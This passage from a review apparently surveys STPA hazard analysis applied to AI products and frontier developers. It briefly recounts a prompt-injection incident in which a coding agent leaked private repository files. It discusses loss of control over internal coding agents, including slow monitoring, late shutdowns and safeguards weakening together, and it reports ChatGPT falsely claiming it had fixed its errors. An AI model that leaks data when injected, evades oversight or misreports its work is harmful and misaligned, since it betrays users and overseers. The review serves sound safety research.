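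Thomas (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, gave ChatGPT the handbook and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. It listed component failures, such as a fault in the temperature control, instead of states of the whole satellite. When Thomas pointed out mistakes, it returned the answer with a few words changed and a confident statement that it now followed the rules. After two hours and 22 rounds of correction, Thomas had two acceptable hazards. A person learning STPA would have needed about a tenth of the time. Thomas used simple prompts and did not try to improve them, and models have improved greatly since, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest.

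Raeisdanaei and colleagues got better results a year later. They built free software for managing an STPA and connected it to GPT-4o, a model that could read the diagram of the control structure. They asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios for an aircraft's brakes, an example from the handbook. People familiar with STPA then rated the output:

| Rating | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios |
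|---|---|---|
| Correct and useful | 39 (78%) | 49 (98%) |
| Correct but useless | 6 (12%) | 1 (2%) |
| Incorrect | 5 (10%) | 0 |

The figure of 98% is too high. The researchers had included hazards from other examples in the handbook, such as a satellite that cannot collect data, and 22 of the 50 loss scenarios concerned these hazards. One of them, "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes. The raters accepted all 22 as correct and useful, even though the paper defines an incorrect scenario as one that does not pertain to the system or its environment. If those 22 are counted as incorrect, 27 of the 50 scenarios are useful, or 54%.

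These ratings cover only what the model wrote, not the hazards it left out. The handbook is also public, so the example may have been in the model's training data. In a smaller test in the same paper, which had more encouraging results, the researchers asked the model which losses each hazard could cause. Its answers included every link recorded in the handbook. They also suggested some that were missing, such as the link between exposing a bystander to radiation and injuring one. A model may therefore be useful for checking an analysis people have already written.

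Tetteh and colleagues (July 2026) designed their tool so that the model could not skip a step. The model proposes the controllers and their commands. Ordinary software then creates four blank table entries for each command, one for each way it could be unsafe, and the model must either fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. This guarantees that the table is complete, but only for the commands the model proposed.

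The number of unsafe control actions depended heavily on the model. On three systems (automatic emergency braking, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing controller), GPT-4o wrote an average of 45 per system and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 183. Repeated runs of the same model on these systems usually gave similar totals. Totals varied more when the tool analysed its own design, with a standard deviation of between 2% and 28% of the average, depending on the instructions. Both models are well behind the best available in late 2026. The counts measure only how much a model writes, so some of Claude's additional entries may be important and others may be padding.

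The researchers also applied STPA to the drafting tool itself, treating the model, the automatic checks and the engineer as controllers. The hazards included sending out a report that still contains errors, and a system description that someone has altered to steer the analysis. The researchers derived 29 rules for the tool from this analysis, including one against inventing safety standards, and tested the rules with 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour. With the 21 rules that govern the content of an analysis, the average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2.

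Thomas had sketched a similar analysis in 2024, with the human expert as the controller and ChatGPT as the controlled process. In one unsafe control action, the expert accepts wrong or incomplete results. This could happen because a model produces text faster than anyone can read it carefully, so the expert starts to look only for obvious mistakes. The raters who approved the satellite scenario may also have looked only for obvious mistakes.

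### Whether drafting solves the cost problem

Language models make it much cheaper to write an STPA, but somebody still has to check it. Suppose that a model drafts 183 unsafe control actions and four loss scenarios for each. That makes 732 scenarios. If an engineer spends three minutes on each one, the review takes

732 × 3 ÷ 60 ≈ 37 hours.

This is longer than the 26 hours that Google's engineers needed for their entire analysis of road closures. If 10% of the unsafe control actions are wrong, as in the 2025 trial, the engineer will have to find about 18 errors among the 183. Chopart found that researchers have paid little attention to filtering scenarios, which teams need to do even when people write the scenarios. Better models will make fewer errors and can help with the filtering, but in a safety-critical project, someone has to be confident that the model did not discard an important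 scenario.

Handing the analysis to a model could also remove some of its benefits. MacCafferty and Bumgardner valued STPA partly because it made testers and engineers talk to each other, and Google's teams learned about missing feedback by drawing their own control structures. In one of Klein and colleagues' teaching examples, nobody responds to an alert because two teams share the duty and each believes the other is on call. A model could suggest this in seconds, but someone would still have to ask both teams who they think is on call.

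## Case studies of AI products

Since 2022, researchers have applied STPA to image generators, a hospital alarm, an insulin pump, an office assistant and aircraft controlled by neural networks. Shalaleh Rismani of McGill University led a group, including several Google researchers, that did much of the early work. The group began by asking practitioners what they thought of STPA.

### First reactions

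*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer introduced FMEA and STPA and asked how each might fit into the participants' work. Many were somewhat familiar with methods like FMEA, but parts of STPA were new to them. They liked that STPA starts with the harm to be avoided, and they found its list of four ways a command can be unsafe a helpful prompt.

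Some of the interviewees' doubts were about their employers. One product manager thought companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person" to do this work. Interviewees also had doubts about the method, asking how anyone could analyse a large language model that has no defined use, or draw a control structure for the inside of a model. Both problems recur in the later case studies.

These were first impressions from interviews of about an hour, which was too short to discuss the fourth step properly. Several interviewees also wanted to see concrete results from STPA before they spent time on it.

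### An image generator

The group's next study, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), analysed a typical text-to-image product. They based their description of the product on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who built or evaluated such systems. The lead author then applied both STPA and FMEA to three parts of the system, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

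| Part of the system | Unsafe control actions (STPA) | Failure modes (FMEA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with its filters | 16 | 14 |
| A filmmaker using the product | 9 | 11 |
| **Total** | **47** | **47** |

The two methods produced the same number of findings for the same effort, but the counts mean little because Rismani and colleagues did not try to make the lists complete.

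STPA and FMEA differed more in their findings. In the control structure for the training data, a responsible AI team sets requirements, a product team designs filters to meet them, and the filters remove unsuitable material. One unsafe control action is the responsible AI team giving its requirements too late for the product team to use them. The FMEA has no row for this because the analyst listed only the six filtering steps. It could have covered the problem if the analyst had included agreeing the requirements as a step.

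STPA also exposed missing feedback in the finished product, which has separate filters for prompts and images. The product team adjusts the image model but does not see the results from the filters, which the other team designed. The product team could therefore put the wrong limits on the model without knowing.

Both methods revealed a problem that the researchers had not seen discussed before. A filter meant to remove foreign-language text might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the product might then fail to interpret prompts from members of those groups.

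This is the only case study here that compares STPA with another method, but the same person did both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other. The analyst also knew that STPA was supposed to be good at analyzing interactions. The product was a composite, so no company could act on the findings.

### PHASE and its adaptations

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) turned this experience into a guide called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which they have since revised. Their case studies were the same image generator and two medical systems. One medical system predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies before doctors suspect it. A Dutch hospital runs it in "shadow mode", so doctors do not act on its predictions. The other, a Canadian research project, uses reinforcement learning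 (a form of training by trial and error) to choose insulin doses for people with diabetes.

PHASE keeps STPA's four steps but adapts each of them.

The analyst looks for injuries, poor performance and social harms, such as lost privacy or a product that works badly for some groups. The analyst also draws the boundary around a process, such as preparing data, because developers control the data and design but not exactly what the model learns. In the sepsis case, this helped identify the hazard that the training data might contain traces of doctors' suspicions. For example, if doctors order extra tests when they suspect sepsis, the model could learn to treat those tests as a sign of sepsis. It would then do well on past records but warn doctors only about babies they were already worried about.

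**Control structure.** PHASE allows the same component to play different roles. The sepsis alarm is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but the alarm system is a controller above the doctors if the hospital requires them to follow it. Rismani and colleagues drew both versions, leaving out nurses and parents for simplicity, though a nurse might well be the first to notice that a baby is unwell. The unsafe control actions include failing to raise an alarm when the risk is high, and raising so many alarms that doctors stop responding.

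The step of identifying unsafe control actions needed the least change. PHASE sorts the results into malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of communication. It also reminds analysts that whether an action is dangerous may depend more on the social setting than on technical timing. For example, a filter threshold that suits one group of users can silence another.

PHASE adds loss scenarios in which retraining, updates or new uses change what a system can do and the safeguards do not keep up. Leveson had already described this problem as "asynchronous evolution", so the addition is more a reminder than an extension of STPA, although Rismani and colleagues say that traditional STPA does not typically consider it. The reminder is useful because developers update AI models far more often than manufacturers redesign pacemakers.

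The insulin case needed few of these adaptations. A learned controller sets the amount and timing of each dose, a pump delivers it, and a sensor reports the patient's glucose level. The analysts listed 17 unsafe control actions, such as setting too large a dose, which can lower blood sugar dangerously. The possible causes included a badly designed training reward and a sensor that takes readings more or less often than the controller is designed for. They also included a broken pump and a faulty sensor, which an FMEA would almost certainly have covered.

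None of the three analyses led to a reported change in a product. PHASE stops at loss scenarios and does not cover writing safety requirements. The group tested the guide on graduate students and revised it in response to their comments.

### Harms that people disagree about

The first step of STPA is easier in aviation because everyone agrees that a crash is a loss. The losses for the image generator were losses of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. People disagree about what several of these mean and how much each matters. An artist may want a provocative image that some viewers consider harmful.

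The image generator also has two conflicting hazards, producing an unsafe image and being unable to produce an image at all. Suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 prompts ask for something harmful. A loose filter blocks 800 of these, along with 500 harmless prompts. A strict filter blocks 950 harmful prompts and 5,000 harmless ones. Switching from the loose filter to the strict one would block 150 more harmful prompts and 4,500 more harmless ones. STPA identifies both hazards, but someone still has to decide how many harmless prompts it is acceptable to block to prevent one harmful image.

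Aircraft designers face trade-offs too, but they work with settled priorities and decades of regulation. For AI products, PHASE suggests consulting the people affected, regulations and published lists of harms. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the guide cannot force anyone to be thorough, but argue that a written list of losses makes omissions visible. This helps only if people outside the company can see the list.

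Broad losses can also make the rest of the analysis less informative. In the insulin study, the analysts linked every hazard to every loss, from death to wasted money, so the links do not help a team decide what to fix first.

Some disputes are about whether a product should exist. In their interview study, Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that guesses people's gender. STPA might make the software slightly safer, but would not address the objection to automating that judgement.

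### From a hazard to a rule for an agent

AI agents are harder to analyse than image generators because they can combine tools in ways nobody planned. In one incident, hidden instructions led a coding agent to read files in a private GitHub repository and publish their contents. Reading files and publishing text are both ordinary actions for a coding agent, but combining them caused the harm.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes using STPA to decide which combinations of tool calls to forbid, and a separate program to enforce the decision. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change an event and send an email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when they already have a meeting with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the email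 about the change reveals the medical appointment.

The path from what people value to an enforceable rule runs as follows:

| Stage | Privacy | Notification |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The user wants medical details kept private | Colleagues want to know about changes |
| Loss | Private information leaks | Colleagues find out too late |
| Dangerous behaviour | The agent puts private details in an email | The agent moves a meeting without telling everyone |
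| Requirement | Emails contain only essential details unless the user authorises more | The agent promptly tells all other attendees about a change |
| Rule | An email must not contain anything that is private from its recipient, including information derived from private details | One email to each attendee must directly follow every update |

In the handbook's terms, the unsafe control action for privacy is that the agent sends an email to a colleague when its text contains details of an event the colleague is not attending.

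The last row matters because the requirements contain words like "essential", which a language model might misjudge, while the rules refer to labels and tool calls, which an ordinary program can check before each call runs. Doshi and colleagues would have every tool label its data as public or private and declare whether it can send data elsewhere. The program could then block an action, require it, allow it or ask the user. It would ask only in uncertain or high-stakes cases, because people who get too many requests stop paying attention to them.

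Deciding what counts as derived information is the hard part. The agent has read the whole calendar before it writes to Bob, so any sentence in the email might draw on the medical appointment. Strictly speaking, even the new meeting time draws on it, because the agent moved the meeting to make room for the treatment. A program that applied the privacy rule this literally would block the email that the other rule requires. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes, having it use approved templates, or asking the user. The first two options make the agent less flexible, and the third interrupts the user.

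The idea was tested in Alloy, a tool that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found ways for private data to leak without the rules but found none when the rules were applied, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is a stronger result than a test on a few hundred examples, but it assumes that the labels are right. If the calendar labels the appointment "public", the guarantee no longer protects it. The program that would enforce the rules on real agents is planned but not yet built.

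The paper uses only part of STPA, moving from losses to requirements without a control structure or a table of unsafe control actions. This may have left a flaw in the notification rule. The rule applies whenever the agent calls the update tool, so the agent would have to email everyone about a change even if the calendar rejected it. STPA's fourth step requires analysts to ask why a correct command might have no effect, and asking this would probably have revealed the flaw.

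Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with a narrow job because precise requirements are hard to write for general-purpose agents. The interviewed practitioners raised the same concern. The approach could suit a company that builds a scheduling assistant, but it offers less to the developer of the general-purpose model the assistant uses.

The drafting tool that Tetteh and colleagues analysed is also a language model system with a narrow task. Its hazards include unlogged calls to the model and governing rules that change between runs. This is one of the few cases in which researchers turned the findings into rules and measured how those rules affected the system's behaviour.

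### A drone that learned to fly

Some AI systems control machines directly. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to controllers trained by reinforcement learning and tries it on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The work had funding from the US Army.

Senczyszyn and colleagues applied STPA to a drone in which a single neural network turns sensor readings into flight commands. A conventional drone has separate modules for jobs such as navigation and obstacle avoidance, and an analyst can examine each one. Because this drone had no such modules, the researchers divided the mission into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. For obstacle avoidance, the unsafe control actions included steering away too late, too weakly or when there was nothing to avoid.

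They then flew the simulated drone past obstacles in different winds:

| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 metres per second | 100% |
| 4.5 metres per second | 95% |
| 9 metres per second | 55% |
| 18 metres per second | 40% |

Even in still air, the drone got past the tree in all 20 flights but came closer to it than the 0.25 metres that the analysis had set as a safety constraint. An evaluation that only counted successful flights would have missed this, which is a point in favour of starting from hazards. The effect of wind is weaker evidence for STPA, since an experienced test engineer would probably vary the wind anyway.

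Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second if the obstacles resemble those in training. This is hard to reconcile with the broken constraint, or with a 5% failure rate at that wind speed. Twenty flights are also too few to show that failures are rare. A drone that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 20 flights in a row.

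The analysis led the team to add training stages with increasingly strong wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The team has not yet reported whether these changes worked.

### What a neural network hides

To explain an unsafe command, an STPA analyst normally examines the controller's model of the process it controls and where that model came from. Google's engineers could establish that their road closure program operated as if Maps matched the last list it had received. Nobody can inspect the drone's network in the same way to find its estimate of the distance to the tree. The network may not represent distance as a separate quantity, because training rewarded it only for flying well.

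People who build other kinds of models describe the same difficulty. One researcher in the interviews said that a large model's functions are spread through it without clear boundaries. PHASE treats a change in a model's internal representation as a change in its process model. This lets the analyst include the representation in the diagram, but the analyst still cannot say what it contains.

The fourth step, which is supposed to explain why unsafe control actions happen, is weakened most. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the crashes in wind mainly to steering with the wrong amount of force, which describes what the drone did but doesn't explain why. The network might have had too little training in wind, misestimated how far the drone was drifting, or learned that wide detours reduce its reward too much. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and the flight paths alone may not be enough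 to identify the cause. More training in wind is a sensible guess, but the team can find out whether it works only by trying it.

STPA has always covered pilots, whose thinking is also hidden from analysts. But analysts can ask pilots what they thought was happening, and can draw on decades of research into how people misread instruments. They have no comparable body of knowledge about a newly trained network.

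After the drone's network is retrained, the team can no longer rely on the limits it measured earlier. Training in strong wind, for example, might make the drone better at handling gusts but worse at handling a cluster of trees in still air. The team would have to repeat its tests after every round of training before relying on any wind limit. Much of the rest of the analysis still applies, because flying into a tree is a hazard whatever the network has learned.

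### Limits around the network

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by enforcing the safety constraint outside the neural network. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyzes such a design for a planned US Air Force flight test. A neural network would steer one aircraft, the wingman, into formation with another flown by a person. A separate program would check each command and change any that would bring the two aircraft too close together or take the wingman outside the test area.

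The program looks for the command closest to the network's that still satisfies every limit. In a simplified version for collisions, the limit could be

closing speed ≤ 0.1 × (distance − minimum distance),

with distances in metres and speed in metres per second. If the minimum distance is 100 metres, the wingman may approach at up to 20 metres per second from 300 metres away, at 5 from 150 metres, and not at all from 100. If the network asks for 12 metres per second at a distance of 150 metres, the program reduces it to 5. If it asks for 3, the program does nothing. The rule limits speed as well as distance because an aircraft that is still far enough away may already be approaching too fast to stop in time.

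When the controller is an opaque neural network, STPA is probably most useful for identifying which limits matter and what information is needed to enforce them. Neither task requires an explanation of the network's behavior, such as why it commanded a higher speed.

The analysis also helps reveal weaknesses in the program itself. The control structure includes the ground station, both aircraft and any others nearby. Hobbs and colleagues list loss of GPS as a condition that could bring aircraft too close together or take one outside its permitted airspace. The program calculates distances from the aircraft's positions, so it could let a dangerous command through if those positions are wrong. The same error could also cause the network to err, which would make the position error a common cause failure.

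The test design therefore includes other safeguards. A monitor returns control to a human safety pilot if the aircraft exceeds limits on quantities such as speed or angle. The pilot can also take over at any time, and does not need GPS to see the other aircraft. The team added a softer constraint that the wingman should fly no higher than the lead aircraft when within 500 feet of it, so that the pilot can keep the lead aircraft in view. They intended to train the network with constraints of this kind.

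The Air Force has also used STPA on a real AI-piloted aircraft. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes how the 40th Flight Test Squadron applied the method before flight tests of the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning first flew it in July 2023. Their inputs included the aircraft's state, outside objects and the safety limits. Giving a network the limits may help it stay within them, but an independent check is still needed to enforce them.

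External limits work well when engineers can measure how close a system is to danger. Distance between aircraft is easy to define, and labels can serve a similar purpose for private data. Engineers have no such measure for whether a chatbot's answer will mislead a patient. Limits also protect only against hazards someone thought to include.

### How much the cases prove

The researchers chose which systems to analyze, and most of those systems were not in use. The image generator was a composite, the calendar agent was an invented example, the drone existed in simulation and the formation flight was hypothetical. The two medical systems were real projects, but neither was treating patients. The cases show that people can carry out most of STPA on AI products and get plausible results. Apart from the image generator study, they do not compare those results with what a fault tree or an FMEA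 would have found.

It is also hard to tell which findings are right. Rismani and colleagues checked their results for the image generator against published research. This check can confirm problems that were already known, but not the new ones, which are the main reason to do the analysis. Accident records would be a better test, but they don't exist for most of these products, as they do for self-driving cars.

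The sepsis alarm is safer to check because it runs in shadow mode, so doctors do not yet act on its warnings. The hospital could compare its predictions with what later happened to each baby, and researchers could then count how often it missed a case, gave a false warning or gave a correct one too late to help. They could not yet check whether too many alarms make doctors stop responding.

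## Studies of frontier developers as control structures

In their study of an image generator, Rismani and colleagues drew two of the company's teams as controllers. Since 2025, other researchers have treated a whole frontier developer as the system, with its leaders, safety staff, engineers and models in the control structure. The fullest of these studies, published by Carlucci and colleagues in June 2026, concerns an AI agent that writes software inside the company that built it.

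### The company on one map

An engineer gives the agent a task, the agent writes and runs code, and people and programs check the result before it enters the company's shared codebase. That codebase may contain the software that trains, tests or monitors AI models, so an error could weaken the company's control over the agent.

The agent is both a controlled process and a controller. Engineers and safety staff give it commands, and it changes the codebase. Other models act as controllers too, for instance by monitoring the agent or reviewing its code. The table shows some of the controllers in the study:

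| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive in charge of safety | Decisions about training and deployment | Approve or restrict a model; allow internal use before a full audit | None described in public documents |
| Safety and security team | The agent | Shut it down; replace its output with that of a more trusted model | Alerts from monitoring; reports from staff |
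| Engineer | The agent | Set a task; change its permissions; shut it down | Its replies and the code it writes |
| Code reviewer | Changes to the codebase | Approve; reject | The change; an AI reviewer's comments; test results |
| Coding agent | The codebase | Write code; run commands | The code already there; results of its commands |

Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the changes that AI makes inside the company in time to prevent serious harm. Ordinary bugs count only if they contribute to that state. The definition covers much more than the permanent escape of an AI system, so an analyst can look for checks that have stopped working or take too long.

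The study draws the system boundary at the edge of the company and lists six losses from the company's point of view: intellectual property, ethical standards, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and control over its infrastructure or codebase. The list omits injury and death, which Carlucci and colleagues treat as losses to a society affected by the company's outputs. Drawing the boundary there keeps the analysis manageable, but it gives a team no direct reason to look for ways the agent could hurt people outside the company.

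*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes the general dilemma of where to draw the boundary. If designers draw it too tightly, they never address some of the risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to deal with risks they cannot control.

### A company assembled from public documents

Carlucci and colleagues had no access to any company's internal records. They based their description of a generic developer on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in which each company sets out the dangers it tests for and the safeguards it intends to use. They also drew on system cards (technical reports that accompany new models), risk reports, and Californian and European law. They kept research papers, whistleblowers' accounts and investigative journalism separate, as evidence of whether real companies behave as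 described.

The generic company restricts access to its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It runs at least some agents in restricted environments, uses AI models to monitor them, and has people review code before it enters the shared codebase. Staff can report worrying behaviour anonymously. Carlucci and colleagues asked what could still go wrong with these safeguards in place.

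Some real companies may fall well short of this description. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' published commitments. On risk governance, the median company scored 20%, while a hypothetical company combining the best commitments from any developer would have scored 75%. The generic developer is a similar composite. It lacks only what none of the sources described, so any particular developer may lack a safeguard that the composite has.

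### Gaps in the written concept

STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which Fleming developed at MIT in 2015, is a way to check a written concept for gaps before anyone designs the system. The analyst turns the text into a list of control relationships, each with a controller, a command, a process and feedback. If the text leaves one of these out, the analyst records the gap instead of guessing. The analyst also checks that somebody is responsible for each safety constraint and that controllers that share a process coordinate.

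Carlucci and colleagues listed 21 control relationships and found about 50 points that were incomplete or inconsistent. The public documents were fairly thorough about everyday checks such as monitoring and code review. They had much less on who sets the rules. Four commands had no named controller:

- deciding which sensitive systems a model may use, and keeping that decision up to date
- assessing the catastrophic risks of internal use and summarising them every quarter
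- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The companies may have someone doing each of these jobs. But California law requires developers to assess catastrophic risk and report incidents, so outsiders have some reason to expect to know who is responsible.

The documents covered access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated tests and restricted environments, but Carlucci and colleagues could not find out who writes or revises the rules behind these safeguards. If no one is responsible for these rules, a company could grant many small exceptions and never review their combined effect.

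The study also concludes that a named executive can widen a model's deployment but no named person can narrow it. However, its own table gives the same executive the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. It would be more accurate to say that the public documents do not show who can pull back a model already in use. This gap still matters because a company might need to pull a model back quickly.

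Carlucci and colleagues then checked their derived requirements against the outside evidence and marked each as met, violated or unknown. Each requirement marked unknown becomes a request for disclosure. They do not report how many requirements fell into each group, so readers can't tell whether journalists or whistleblowers had already provided enough evidence to judge some of them.

It is also unclear whether finding these gaps required STECA. An ordinary chart of who is responsible for what would have shown the same four if its author had thought to list the same tasks.

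### Shutdown orders that come too late

The STPA covers a smaller part of the company, excluding executives and the board. It has three controllers (the engineer, the safety and security team, and the agent) and seven commands, from which Carlucci and colleagues derived 22 unsafe control actions.

In the highlighted example, the safety team shuts down the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. The team may recognise the danger but have to wait for approval, or the alert may sit in a queue.

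A shutdown prevents the harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is done.

According to the study's public sources, a person sees an alert roughly 30 minutes after the agent finishes an interaction. If a harmful change reached the company's servers within 20 minutes, a faster decision would not help, because detection alone takes too long. The company would have to detect problems sooner or slow the agent down. Carlucci and colleagues propose a constraint that limits the agent's speed or holds back its output until oversight has caught up. The company would then lose some of the speed that makes agents attractive.

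A language model proposed about 250 loss scenarios to explain the unsafe control actions. These were too detailed to be useful, so a separate instance of the model grouped them into 35 general ones. Several are organisational. For example, staff may know they should stop the agent but expect to suffer for it, or each controller may assume another is watching. People may also be slower to issue or obey an order after a false alarm. These causes are plausible, but most would apply to any organisation with alarms, such as a hospital or a power station. They give a developer good questions to ask but don't identify its own weak points.

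Some of the links between findings are doubtful. One of the study's eight hazards is that the agent works faster than its overseers can respond. The table does not link a late shutdown to this hazard, although it seems the obvious example, and links it to three others instead. The table also links shutting down a normally working agent to two hazards that the shutdown could hardly cause, including a mismatch between the safeguards and the model's capabilities. The column for commands that last too long or end too soon is empty, so the table omits the case of ending a restriction on the agent too early.

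A real case of late feedback came to light a month after the study. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, recounts reports that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, another AI company. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The data known to be affected, answers to a test of hacking skills, was fairly harmless.

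The case fits the scenario of missing or delayed feedback and shows that the delay can be far longer than 30 minutes. It only weakly confirms the STPA, because almost anyone could have predicted that alerts might arrive late. The direct victim was also outside the boundary that Carlucci and colleagues drew.

### Safeguards that weaken together

In FRAM, Hollnagel's alternative to control-based analysis, the analyst assumes that the controls work as designed and asks whether ordinary work could still lead to trouble. The analyst lists the functions that people and machines perform, and what each one needs, what it produces and what regulates it. The analyst then traces how the functions depend on each other and considers what happens if several are at the lax end of their normal range at once.

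Carlucci and colleagues modelled four working functions: giving the agent tasks, writing code, checking and merging it, and monitoring the agent. They treated two more, providing computing resources and setting policy, as background functions. Policy affects all four working functions, so a policy change can weaken several safeguards at once.

In correlated control drift, a developer's controls weaken over several months through decisions that are each reasonable by themselves. Staff grant more exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the amount of code grows. These decisions all reduce control because they respond to the same pressures, such as deadlines and too many false alarms.

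A simple calculation shows why this is easy to miss. Suppose that a harmful change has to get past three independent checks, and that each check misses 1 harmful change in 20. The probability that all three miss it is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

If each check becomes laxer and misses 1 in 5, the probability rises to

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 1 in 125.

Each team sees its own check become four times worse, but only someone who looks at all three checks would notice that the company's overall risk has become 64 times higher. The real figure could be worse, because checks that depend on the same policies and pressures are unlikely to be independent.

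The study describes three other patterns. When a company replaces the model behind an agent, the agent's abilities change suddenly, but the monitoring is still calibrated to the old model. As the agent adds code, tests and documentation, its own work gradually becomes the standard by which people judge its later work. Reviewers who read the agent's explanation along with the code may check whether the code fits the explanation instead of forming their own view.

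Carlucci and colleagues discarded two further patterns, one as unrealistic given the safeguards and the other as ordinary software quality management. This is reassuring, since many hazard analyses keep everything they find. A bigger weakness is that FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, and the study had only descriptions of how they are supposed to work. It did not measure whether drift is happening at any company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some published commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification. This is consistent with drift, but weakening a written policy is different from reviewing code less carefully.

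STPA produced only some of these findings. The finding about missing owners came from STECA, which shares STPA's theory, and the finding about drift came from FRAM, which belongs to a rival school. Leveson's theory does cover gradual decline, as in her account of Bhopal, but the STPA table considers one command at a time, and no row covers several safeguards weakening together.

### The methods the study set aside

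Carlucci and colleagues considered several older methods but did not run any. They rejected fault trees because these focus on broken parts and need a clear triggering event, and rejected event trees and bow-ties for the same reasons. They rejected FMEA because it covers components one at a time. They argue that HAZOP assumes each part of a process has a clear intended behaviour, and that it does not suit a system in which something may be working against the controls.

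They also decided against estimating probabilities. Analysts have no agreed way to divide a loss of control into steps, no past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and only immature tests of how likely a model is to misbehave.

The objection to FMEA is strong for this system because few of the findings concern a single faulty component, but the objection to trees is weaker. NASA's fault tree handbook covers more than broken parts, and Touzet and colleagues drew a bow-tie with the loss of control over an AI agent at its centre. An event tree could also include the late shutdown. The analyst would start from a harmful change and ask whether the monitor detects it, whether the alert reaches the team before the change spreads, and whether the team then acts in time. If the probabilities were known, the tree would also show which delay matters most.

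The gradual patterns are harder to represent in a tree. An analyst could calculate the risk before and after the three checks become less strict, as above, but would first have to suspect that they were changing together. The tree doesn't show the pressures that cause the change.

The argument against HAZOP also applies to FRAM, one of the methods the study used. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and that an agent deliberately working against its controls would violate this assumption. They kept FRAM because their four patterns don't require a hostile agent, but a HAZOP team could limit its analysis in the same way.

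The study therefore shows only that analysts who examine a company can find risks that tests of its model would miss. It compared its methods with testing, not with other kinds of hazard analysis, so a good fault tree or HAZOP team might have found many of the same problems.

### A table of causes for losing control

In a December 2025 paper, revised in February 2026, Barrett and colleagues instead tried to give analysts a general list of ways AI can cause a loss of control. An analyst could use the list as prompts when doing the fourth step of STPA on a particular system.

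The list is a table of just over 20 rows, each linking a command to a way it can go wrong, a cause, and the characteristic of AI behind that cause. In one row, people fail to restrict a system because they have come to depend on it, and the characteristic behind this is the high value of AI. In another, the controller's decisions come at the wrong time because the AI's reasoning is broader and deeper than the controller's. Analysts studying a system can read the table from effect to cause, and regulators can read it in the other direction to see what a given characteristic might lead to.

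Some of the causes have little to do with the technology. A government may relax its rules after a few years without an accident, mistaking good luck for proof that the rules were unnecessary. Several actors may want a safety limit but disagree on what it should be. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and formal reviews of every change, so that people notice a weakening control system before a triggering event exposes it.

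The table covers only one simple arrangement, in which people oversee a system that contains an AI model during normal operation. Barrett and colleagues leave out:

- managers and regulators above the overseers, except for the rules they set
- overseers who use AI themselves, and AI systems that act as controllers
- people who deliberately undermine the controls
- harm from interactions between separate AI systems
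- the design, development and retirement of a system

These omissions matter a lot for a frontier developer. In the company that Carlucci and colleagues describe, AI models monitor the agent and review its code, and executives decide when people may start to use the agent. Barrett and colleagues' table covers the bottom of such a structure, where an engineer oversees an agent, but little of the rest of the company.

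They tested the table on an invented example, an AI agent that reads suspects' messages for an intelligence agency and reports possible bomb plots. Human controllers check samples of the messages it reported and of those it did not. The unsafe control actions include leaving an inadequate agent in operation and putting one back into service, wrongly believing it is safe. One cause is that the controllers miscalculate the agent's error rate from the samples. Another is that a small change, such as an extra keyword, unexpectedly alters the agent's behaviour.

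Barrett and colleagues found the table easy to use, and many of its rows were relevant. But they wrote both the table and the example. A better test would be to give the same system to two groups of analysts, one with the table and one without, and compare their findings. Barrett and colleagues do not claim that their approach is the best, and say they did not compare it with any other.

They also respond to the worry that very advanced AI may be impossible to control. They argue that drawing the control structure could still be useful in that case, because it might show designers that the system is uncontrollable and that they should not build it. This would work only if the diagram revealed the problem, and the dispute over systems with aims of their own is largely about whether it would.

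### Cost, traceability and safety cases

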